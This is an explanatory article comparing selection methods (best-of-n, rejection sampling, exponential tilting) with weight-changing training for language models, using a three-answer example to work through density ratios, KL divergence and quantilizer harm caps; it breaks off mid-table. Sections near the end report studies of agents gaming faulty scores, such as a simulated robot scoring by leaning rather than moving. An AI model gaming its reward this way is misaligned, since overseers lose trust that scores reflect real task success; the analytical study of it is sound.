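# Reweighting a language model's behaviors versus changing them: what selection and training can each do

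## Two ways to act on what a model does

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible reply, and a sampling routine draws one at random. Developers who dislike the result can keep the model as it is and choose among its replies, which is called selection. Or they can make other replies likely by changing the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behavior. This is called weight-changing training.

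### From a prompt to a distribution

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains. The sampler draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

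The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) starts from this rule. Written out factor by factor, with *x* for the prompt, *y* for an output of *T* tokens and θ for the weights, it is:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

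If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the reply has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each token also becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, so a small change in an early probability can change the rest of the answer.

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats it as a map from each prompt to a distribution over complete responses. Changing the weights to fix the answer to one question changes the whole map, including the answers to questions that nobody checked, whereas selection affects only the response to the current prompt. The wider effect of changing the weights can be useful, since what the model learns from a few thousand examples may carry over to millions of other prompts, but harmful changes can spread in the same way.

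### Selection and training by example

The base model is the model a method starts from. Often it has had only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base begins with George W. Bush and then drifts into the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

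A developer could get closer to the tidy reply without any training. The developer draws fifty continuations from the raw model, has a second program rate them, and shows the user only the highest-rated one. This is best-of-n with n equal to fifty, and it takes about fifty times the computation of a single reply for every prompt.

Fine-tuning is a clear example of the other approach. The developer collects questions with good answers and continues next-token training on them, which adjusts the weights to make the tokens of those answers more probable. Most of the work comes at the start, and afterwards a single sample usually has the right form.

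The scorer is the program that does the rating. It may be a reward model, which is usually itself a language model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. The scorer may also be a classifier that flags dangerous content, or a checker that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution. Lambert warns that a reward model is at best a stand-in for what people want.

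Scorers also drive reinforcement learning, a form of weight-changing training. The current model produces a batch of outputs, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make the tokens of well-rated outputs more likely. Then the cycle repeats with fresh outputs. In its simplest form the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \nabla J(\pi_t)$$

where *J* is the average score of the model's outputs, ∇*J* is the direction in which a change of weights raises that average fastest, and α is the step size. Fine-tuning on text from outside can show the model answers that it would hardly ever have written. Reinforcement learning of this on-policy kind has only the model's own outputs to work with, so it shares with selection a dependence on good answers turning up in the sample.

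### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose that for a certain prompt the base model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.989, an excellent one with probability 0.01 and a harmful one with probability 0.001. Each "answer" here is a whole class of texts that amount to the same answer. Any particular wording of a long reply is extremely improbable, so only the total probability of the class is useful. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly adds up the probability of all correct completions to a question.

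An output's density ratio is its probability after a method is applied divided by its probability under the base model. A method that raises the probability of the excellent answer from 0.01 to 0.5 gives it a density ratio of 50. Because a probability cannot exceed one, the ratio can be at most 100 for the excellent answer and 1,000 for the harmful one.

KL divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) condenses these ratios into one figure. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, over outputs drawn from the new distribution *P*, with *Q* as the base distribution:

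$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the score during reinforcement learning. The objective in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the pretrained model, so a large β keeps the new model close to the pretrained one.

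KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when the probability of a rare answer changes a lot, as the three answers show. A method that always returns the excellent answer is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the base model. A method that deletes the harmful answer and rescales the other two is only 0.001 nats away. A change that makes the harmful answer ten times as common, by taking probability from the ordinary one, is 0.014 nats away, so a KL penalty would barely discourage it.

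### Why exact support is the wrong test

A model's support for a given prompt is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, because *e* raised to any finite power is positive. As Wu and colleagues note, every finite output that the generation rules permit therefore has some probability too. This makes it hard to separate the two approaches by saying that selection can return only what the base model could already have produced, whereas training can add something new. The base model could already have produced any of these outputs.

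Support in this exact sense excludes almost nothing. A model that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write any given 100-token passage with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>470</sup>. That is above zero, so its support contains every short proof and every short recipe for a poison. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call strict support "too weak for capability analysis" for this reason. However long a developer trains against an output, it stays in the model's support, because finite scores always give it a probability above zero.

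It follows that any model with full support is formally a reweighting of any other that uses the same vocabulary. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, write the identity out:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

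The two base-model terms cancel, so the equation holds for any new model. If we treat the logarithm as a score, the new model is the distribution that maximizes average score minus KL divergence from the base model. This correspondence between models and scores comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which used it to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) restates it as a theorem about any model, however it was fine-tuned.

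Mitchell and colleagues put the identity to practical use. They computed the ratio of a small model's next-token probabilities after fine-tuning to those before, then multiplied the probabilities of a much larger, untuned model by that ratio at each token. In their example, someone asks where Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favors a place as the answer but can't supply the right city. The large untuned model encodes the relevant facts but tends to give the year. Combining them produces the right city. Averaged over three families of models, the procedure closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small fine-tuned model and a large one, without changing the large model's weights.

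But somebody had fine-tuned the small model first. The identity supplies the right score only to a person who already has the trained model, or a good imitation of it. Even a perfect score leaves the matter of finding the output: if the base model produces an answer once in a trillion samples, a method that waits for it to appear must draw about a trillion. (Mitchell's group avoided the search by adjusting one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole outputs.)

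We can therefore compare methods by how large a density ratio they can produce for the outputs that matter, how many samples they need to do so, and whether they change the weights. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relates the density ratio to the number of samples. It measures what share of the desired distribution of answers has a density ratio of at least *N* relative to the model. Up to constant factors, that share is how far best-of-n falls short of the desired answers when it draws on the order of *N* samples. If we always want the excellent answer, the ratio is 100, so ten samples will mostly fail and several hundred will mostly succeed. When the researchers trained models on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence from the data kept improving while this coverage measure sometimes got worse, and at large *N* coverage predicted success better.

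Changing a model's weights does not by itself remove the computation that sampling requires. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) counts an answer as within the base model's support if its probability is at worst polynomially small. For such answers, the number of training steps also grows polynomially, which is a manageable rate. When the base model does hardly better than uniform guessing, reinforcement learning may need exponentially many steps.

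### What a sampling budget can reach

Effective support replaces "probability above zero" with "likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples". An output with probability *s* turns up at least once in *n* independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>n</sup>. For the three answers this gives:

| Answer | Base probability | Chance of appearing in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Largest possible density ratio |
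|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | nearly 100% | 1 | 1.01 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 63% | 299 | 100 |
| Harmful | 0.001 | 9.5% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

If "likely enough" means a 95% chance, the effective support at a budget of 300 samples includes the excellent answer but not the harmful one. At a budget of 3,000, it includes both.

Researchers draw the boundary in slightly different places. Li and Liu include what search and further optimization can reach. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* applies its threshold to each pair of preceding text and next token, because to answer well a model must both reach the right intermediate point and take the right step from there. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) counts only outputs that earn a reward, since a later round of reinforcement learning could build on them. All of these definitions depend on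 a budget, and the person testing a model may have a far smaller one than its users. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in a thousand samples, a tester who draws 100 samples will probably never see it, but users who send the prompt a million times will see it about a thousand times.

Failing to see an output in samples is weak evidence that the model never produces it. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 samples without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the output would appear more than 350 times in a million requests.

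Token probabilities of exactly zero come from the sampling routine, which in many systems discards unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The formula in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives every token outside the kept set a probability of zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. Temperature, the other common setting, makes the distribution sharper or flatter without removing any tokens.

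These cut-offs remove a lot of ordinary language. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and measured how many of the writers' tokens truncation would have excluded. Top-k with *k* = 10 excluded about 18%, and top-p with *p* = 0.9 about 8%. Truncation is a blunt safety measure because it ranks tokens by likelihood, regardless of harm. Suppose the three answers already differ at their first token. With *p* = 0.95, the ordinary answer reaches the threshold alone, so the excellent answer is removed along with the harmful one. With *p* = 0.995, only the harmful answer is removed, and only because it happens to be the rarest. Truncation also sets its probability to zero only in the sampling routine, so anyone who can run the model with other settings can restore the harmful answer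 at its old probability.

### Three jobs

One goal developers have for these methods is to remove dangerous capabilities, such as detailed help with building a weapon. Removal succeeds only if a person can't get the harmful answer by sampling thousands of times, rewording the prompt or, if the weights are public, training the model further. Another goal is to elicit latent capabilities, which are abilities that the weights can support but that ordinary prompting rarely or never brings out. The excellent answer is a mild case. A user who asks once has a 1% chance of seeing it, and an evaluator who asks once will probably underrate the model.

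The remaining task is to keep rare bad behaviors from surviving. The harmful answer comes up once in a thousand replies without anyone trying to extract it, and a scorer may fail to detect it or even rate it above the ordinary answer.

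## How selection reweights outputs

Rejection sampling, best-of-n and exponential tilting use different rules to turn a scorer's ratings into a choice, and the rule determines every output's density ratio. We assume for now that the scorer correctly rates the excellent answer above the ordinary one and the ordinary one above the harmful one. If the scorer makes mistakes, much of what follows may not hold.

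### Rejection sampling

In its simplest form, rejection sampling is a filter. A program draws an output from the base model, runs a pass-or-fail check on it, and shows it to the user if it passes. Otherwise, the program discards the output and draws again.

Let *p* be the total base probability of the outputs that pass. Selection divides the probability of each passing output by *p*, so these outputs all have a density ratio of 1/*p* and keep their proportions to one another. All other outputs get probability zero. The KL divergence from the base model is log(1/*p*), and the program makes 1/*p* draws on average to get an output that passes.

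The number of draws needed rises quickly as a filter gets stricter. A filter that rejects only the harmful answer accepts a draw with probability *p* = 0.999, so it needs 1.001 draws on average, and it leaves the excellent answer at about 1%. A filter that passes only the excellent answer has *p* = 0.01 and needs 100 draws on average. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports a test with 500 attempts per benchmark in which outputs had to obey a formal grammar. Fewer than 1% were valid, which means more than 100 draws on average for each usable output.

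Rejection sampling can also make some outputs more likely than others without ruling any out. For this the program needs to know each output's density ratio under the target distribution π*, and a number *M* that no ratio exceeds. It draws an output *y* and accepts it with probability equal to *y*'s density ratio divided by *M*. The chance of drawing a particular *y* and then accepting it is

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y) \cdot \frac{\pi^*(y)}{M\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} = \frac{\pi^*(y)}{M}$$

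This probability is proportional to π*(*y*), so the accepted outputs follow the target distribution exactly. Summing it over all outputs gives an acceptance rate of 1/*M*, so each accepted output takes *M* draws on average.

In practice the program has a limited number of draws, *N*, and the largest ratio may be unknown or very large. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) bounds the error in this case. Part of the error comes from outputs whose target ratio is above *M*, because the procedure can't raise them that far. The rest comes from running out of draws before accepting anything, and it shrinks roughly as exp(−*N*/*M*). Raising *M* reduces the first part but requires more draws to keep the second part small.

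### Best-of-n

Best-of-*n* returns the highest-scoring of *n* independent draws, so only the ranking of the scores matters. Doubling every score would not change the result.

To derive the resulting distribution, let *F*(*r*) be the probability that a fresh sample from the base model scores *r* or less, and suppose that ties never happen. For best-of-n to return *y*, one of the draws must be *y* and the other *n* − 1 must all score lower, which has probability *F*(*r*(*y*))<sup>n−1</sup>. Any of the *n* draws can be the winner, so

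$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,F(r(y))^{n-1}, \qquad \text{density ratio} = n\,F(r(y))^{n-1}$$

Because *F* is at most one, the density ratio cannot exceed *n*, and only outputs near the top come close to that limit. With *n* = 16, an output that beats 99% of samples becomes 13.8 times as likely, while the median output becomes 2,048 times less likely. The density ratio is one at *F* = 0.83, so best-of-16 moves probability from the lower 83% of the base model's outputs to the top 17%.

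Ties need a small correction. Let *F*₋(*r*) be the probability of scoring strictly less than *r*. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that if the program breaks ties at random, the density ratio is

$$\frac{F(r)^n - F_-(r)^n}{F(r) - F_-(r)}$$

This fraction equals a sum of *n* terms, each a product of *n* − 1 probabilities, so it is still at most *n*. This limit holds for any scorer, because best-of-n can return *y* only if *y* is among the *n* draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* times *y*'s base probability.

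With *n* = 16, selection makes the harmful answer practically impossible but still usually misses the excellent one. Best-of-16 returns the harmful answer only if all 16 draws are harmful, which has probability 0.001<sup>16</sup>, or 10<sup>−48</sup>. It returns the excellent answer if at least one draw is excellent, which has probability 1 − 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or about 14.9%. It returns the ordinary answer the remaining 85.1% of the time.

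### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

Without ties, the KL divergence has a simple formula. Under the base model, the quantile *U* = *F*(*r*(*y*)) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n it is the largest of *n* such numbers, and the average of log *U* is −1/*n*. The logarithm of the density ratio is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *U*, and its average is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \parallel \pi_{\text{base}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

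The result is 0.19 nats for *n* = 2, 1.84 for *n* = 16 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000, regardless of the model or scorer.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that this formula, which researchers had used for years as if it were always exact, is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. As *n* grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, but the resulting distribution is never further than log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base model, while the formula's value grows without limit.

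Their description of sampling helps explain the bound. The possible outputs lie from worst to best along the interval from 0 to 1, each occupying a stretch as long as its probability. Sampling from the model means picking a random point and returning the output whose stretch contains it. Best-of-n picks *n* random points and returns the output at the highest one. The formula gives the exact KL divergence between the distribution of the highest point and that of a single random point. Returning only the output discards the point's position within its stretch. Discarding information can never increase a KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound for the outputs.

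For the three answers, the true divergence at *n* = 16 is about 0.27 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. Which figure applies to a real model depends on how finely the scorer distinguishes between outputs. If it gives all wordings of the same answer the same score, the divergence is about 0.27 nats. If it also ranks the wordings within each answer, the excellent answer still rises to 14.9%, but the divergence comes close to 1.84 nats because best-of-n now also favors some wordings over others. KL divergence alone therefore doesn't measure how much the quality of the answers has changed.

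Beirami and colleagues also showed that if scores are distinct and no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. With *n* = 16 and no reply more likely than one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. The error becomes large once *n* is well above 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the top-scoring output, because best-of-n then nearly always finds that output and further samples change little. For intermediate cases, they propose an estimator based on the base probability of the winning output. Averaged over the three answers, it gives 0.28 nats, close to the true value.

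### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its score divided by a temperature β, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

Tilting strongly favors high-scoring outputs at a low temperature and stays close to the base model at a high one. Unlike best-of-n, it depends on the size of the differences between scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature.

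Suppose the excellent, ordinary and harmful answers score 1, 0 and −1, and the temperature is 0.5. The multipliers are *e*<sup>2</sup> = 7.39, 1 and *e*<sup>−2</sup> = 0.135. After multiplying and rescaling the probabilities, the excellent answer has a probability of 7.0%, the ordinary one 93.0% and the harmful one 0.013%.

The formula defines a distribution but doesn't give a way to sample from it. Computing *Z* directly would require a sum over every possible output. Rejection sampling avoids this because *Z* cancels out of the acceptance rule. In the method described in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), the program accepts each draw with probability exp((*r* − *r*<sub>max</sub>)/β), where *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest score. In the example, it accepts the excellent answer every time, the ordinary one 13.5% of the time and the harmful one 1.8%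 of the time, for an overall rate of about one draw in seven.

That procedure requires knowing the highest score in advance. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that doesn't. It draws *n* outputs, as in best-of-n, but then picks one at random with probability proportional to *e*<sup>r/β</sup> instead of taking the top scorer. The paper proves that the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the method's output distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. For the three answers at temperature 0.5, its bound guarantees that 16 draws come within about 0.022 nats of the exact tilt.

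The table shows what each method does to the three answers. The number of draws for the tilts is the average under rejection sampling.

| Method | Excellent | Ordinary | Harmful | KL from base (nats) | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 98.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |
| Filter that rejects the harmful answer | 1.001% | 98.999% | 0 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| Best-of-16 | 14.9% | 85.1% | 10<sup>−48</sup> | 0.27 | 16 |
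| Tilt, temperature 0.5 | 7.0% | 93.0% | 0.013% | 0.08 | 7 |
| Tilt, temperature 0.35 | 14.9% | 85.1% | 0.005% | 0.27 | 15 |

### Training that aims at a tilt

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the model's weights, yet its ideal end point is exactly the tilted distribution. To find the maximum of its objective, the average score minus β times the KL divergence, take the logarithm of the tilting formula and solve for the score:

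$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary distribution π gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{base}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_\beta)$$

The term β log *Z* is the same for every π. The other KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals the tilted distribution π<sub>β</sub>. So the tilted distribution is the unique optimum.

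*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* separates a developer's choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. Reinforcement learning approximates the target by adjusting the model's weights, while rejection sampling does so by filtering samples from the unmodified model. If the score and β are the same, both methods aim at the same reweighting of the base model.

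In the three-answer example, training with β = 0.5 would ideally end at the same 7.0%, 93.0% and 0.013%. The excellent answer stays rare because of the penalty for departing from the base model. A model that always gave that answer would have an average score of 1, but subtracting a penalty of 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3 would leave a total of −1.3. The base model's total is 0.009, and the tilted distribution's is 0.031. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. *RL with KL penalties* calls this distribution collapse and lists studies of translation, summarization and other tasks in which unpenalized training made text less fluent and less varied.

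Actual training only approximates the ideal, because the network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution exactly and developers usually stop before the optimum. In a small experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, which has the same tilted target, and rated its outputs with a separate reward model. The score improved only about half as much as it would have under an ideal tilt at the same KL divergence. The equivalence also covers only the prompts in the objective, although the new weights affect responses to other prompts too.

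### When best-of-n and tilting nearly coincide

Best-of-n is an exact tilt, but of a different score. The density ratio *n* *F*<sup>n−1</sup> equals exp((*n* − 1) log *F* + log *n*), so Choi and colleagues describe best-of-n as tilting by the logarithm of an output's quantile, at a temperature of 1/(*n* − 1). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch reach the same conclusion by comparing best-of-n with training. In *BoNBon Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), they show that best-of-n is essentially what KL-penalized reinforcement learning would produce after a transformation of the scores that preserves their order. They also show that this transformation gives the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, which is how often the new output beats one from the base model.

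Whether best-of-n also matches a tilt of the original score depends on how the scores are distributed. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved that the two match for long outputs under the strong assumptions that each token is independent of the others and that a text's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. If *n* = *e*<sup>mδ</sup> for outputs of *m* tokens, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and a tilt that moves δ nats per token from the original model goes to zero as *m* grows.

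Tokens in real text depend heavily on each other. In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar's *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extended the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, provided the score is still a sum of local contributions. Such models are closer to how language models work, although the score from a reward model that judges a whole essay may not be such a sum.

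The required *n* also limits how far these theorems apply in practice. For a 500-token reply, a shift of 0.01 nats per token requires *n* = *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 150 samples, while a shift of 0.1 would require *e*<sup>50</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for outputs of any length, the two distributions are identical only if there is a maximum score and the chance of scoring below a given level falls exponentially as that level drops. The logarithm of the quantile is then a linear function of the score, so tilting by either has the same effect. With a finite set of outputs, the match is only approximate. In their example of *d* equally likely outputs, the gap shrinks as 1/*d*².

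Numerical evidence suggests that best-of-n and the matching tilt are often close even where no theorem applies. When Yang and colleagues generated random models and scores with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two stayed below 0.01 nats for every *n* up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the divergence could be larger but stayed below 0.5 nats. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* gives an example with three outputs, of probability 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, where best-of-n falls short of the best trade-off between score and KL divergence until *n* is about 50.

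*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) estimates which temperature corresponds to a given *n*, again under strong assumptions. The temperature is roughly proportional to 1/√(2 log *n*), so halving it requires raising *n* to the fourth power, for example from 16 to 65,536.

The last row of the table shows another case where two methods are close in KL divergence but differ greatly on a rare output. A tilt at temperature 0.35 returns the excellent answer as often as best-of-16 does, and the KL divergence between the two is only about 0.00005 nats. But the tilt returns the harmful answer once in 20,000 replies, and best-of-16 practically never does. Tilting can't lower a probability by more than a factor of exp(score range / temperature). Best-of-n has no such limit, because each extra draw is another chance to get a better answer. So a proof that the methods are nearly equivalent on average doesn't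 show that they suppress rare bad behavior equally well.

### The power distribution

Tilting doesn't require an outside scorer. The score can be the log-probability that the base model gives its own output, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the self-reward. With this score the exponential factor becomes a power of the base probability, and the result is the power distribution:

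$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta} > 1$$

A temperature of 1 squares every probability before rescaling. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) shows that the resulting distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its own log-probability, with a KL penalty. Researchers call this effect sharpening because it shifts probability toward outputs that were already likely.

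Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens a model's outputs, but it does so one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), which used the power distribution to improve reasoning without training, explains the difference with a toy model that writes two tokens. In a version of that example, the model writes "ab" with probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.28 each. The power distribution with exponent 2 squares the probabilities of whole outputs and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises "ab" to 0.55. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent squares and rescales the probabilities of the first token, which are 0.44 for "a" and 0.56 for "b". This lowers "ab" to 0.38, even though it is the most likely output, because low-temperature sampling doesn't take account of where each token leads, as the power distribution does.

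The power distribution raises the probability of each exact wording to the power α and renormalizes, so it favors probable wordings regardless of quality. Its effect on a class of answers therefore depends on how many wordings the class has. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and an ordinary answer the rest of the time. If the excellent and harmful answers each have one wording and the ordinary answer has 10,000 equally likely ones, setting α = 2 raises the excellent answer to about 50% and the harmful answer to 0.5%. If the ordinary answer also had only one wording, the excellent answer would fall to 0.01%. Sharpening helps when correct answers are concentrated in a few probable wordings and wrong answers are spread across many.

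A program can't add up the powers of all possible outputs' probabilities, but it can compare two outputs without knowing the total. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly rewrites an output from a random point onward and accepts or rejects the new version according to the ratio of probabilities. If run long enough, the algorithm samples from the power distribution, but in bad cases the time required can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

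### What it costs to find a rare output

An output of probability *p* takes an average of 1/*p* independent draws to appear, however good the scorer is. For the same reason, a method that returns one of *n* draws can raise an output's probability from *p* to *q* only if *n* is at least *q*/*p*. This rule requires at least 50 samples to raise the excellent answer from 1% to 50%, and best-of-n actually needs 69.

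The number of samples needed grows exponentially with how far selection moves the output distribution, measured by KL divergence. A filter that moves the distribution by *K* nats needs *e*<sup>K</sup> draws on average, and best-of-n needs at least that many. Moving it by 4.6 nats takes about 100 samples, and 20 nats takes almost half a billion.

Search needs much less sampling when the scorer can evaluate partial answers. Suppose an answer has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. The whole answer is then right with probability one in ten billion. If the scorer can check each step before the model continues, the search needs about ten tries per step, or about 100 short draws in all. Few scorers are this reliable on partial answers, but the reduction can still be large. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing block by block generally gives a similar trade-off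 between score and KL divergence with an *n* ten times smaller.

Gui and colleagues fine-tune a model to imitate best-of-n, so that generating and selecting among candidates happens during training instead of on every request.

Filtering out a rare output takes far fewer draws than finding one. With a correct scorer, a filter needs an average of 1/(1 − *p*) draws to avoid an output of probability *p*. For the harmful answer, with *p* about 0.001, that is 1.001 draws per reply, while finding it would take about 1,000.

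## What happens when the scorer is wrong

Best-of-n limits harm even when the scorer is badly wrong, because it can't make any output more than *n* times as likely as it is under the base model. Let *c*(*y*) be the harm from output *y*, on any scale where harm is zero or positive. Weighting each output's harm by its probability and adding up gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[c] = \sum_y \pi_n(y \mid x)\,c(y) \;\le\; n \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,c(y) = n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[c]$$

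Expected harm under best-of-*n* is therefore at most *n* times the base model's. For the three answers, the worst possible scorer ranks the harmful answer first, so best-of-16 returns it whenever it appears among the 16 draws. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999<sup>16</sup>, or about 1.59%, just below the cap of 16 × 0.1% = 1.6%.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a method around this kind of limit. A *q*-quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by score, and samples at random from the top fraction *q*. Actions in that fraction become 1/*q* times as likely as they were in the trusted distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), sampling from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and sampling from the top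 1% at most 100 times.

With *q* = 1/16, a quantilizer has the same cap as best-of-16. If the scorer is correct, the quantilizer returns the excellent answer 16% of the time, slightly more often than best-of-16 (14.9%). If the scorer ranks the harmful answer first, the quantilizer returns that answer exactly 1.6% of the time.

Taylor proved that no method with the same guarantee can achieve a higher expected score. Suppose we want to limit harm to 16 times the base model's and don't know which outputs are harmful. Then we can't make any output more than 16 times as likely as it is under the base model, since all the harm might come from that output. Under this restriction, we get the highest expected score by giving the top-scoring outputs 16 times their base probability until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

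### What the cap assumes about the base model

The cap for each prompt is a multiple of the base model's rate of harmful answers to that prompt, so it is low only when that rate is low. If someone finds a prompt that makes the base model give a harmful answer 20% of the time, 16 times that is more than 100%, and the cap no longer limits anything. For a catastrophic harm, even a base rate of one in a million might be too high to multiply by 16.

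The guarantee also assumes that whatever the scorer leaves out can only be bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into a part that the score measures and a part that it misses. If the missing part is never positive and averages −*k* under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*. Suppose instead that half of a person's actions do great unmeasured good and the other half do equally great unmeasured harm. The missing part then averages zero, so the bound would subtract nothing, but the top-scoring tenth might all come from the harmful half. Carey shows that if the missing part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

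Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although its real task was to move forward without falling. In all three games, agents that maximized the faulty score did badly at the real task, and quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of human players in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game to which the guarantee applied.

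Repeated use can weaken the cap too. If each reply causes harm independently, the total over a million replies from best-of-16 is still at most 16 times the base model's. But an agent might do harm only by completing several steps in a row. Suppose there are five, each with a base probability of 1%. The base model completes all five once in ten billion attempts. If a program applies best-of-16 at every step and the scorer ranks the harmful steps first, each has a 14.9% chance, and the whole sequence becomes about 720,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Applying the quantilizer once to whole plans would restore the cap, but high-scoring plans are much harder to find by sampling than high-scoring steps.

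### More samples can make the answers worse

A scorer can be right about nearly everything and still do damage as *n* grows. Suppose it correctly ranks the excellent answer above the ordinary one but puts the harmful answer above both. If the true values are 1, 0 and −1, best-of-n gives:

| *n* | Excellent | Harmful | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
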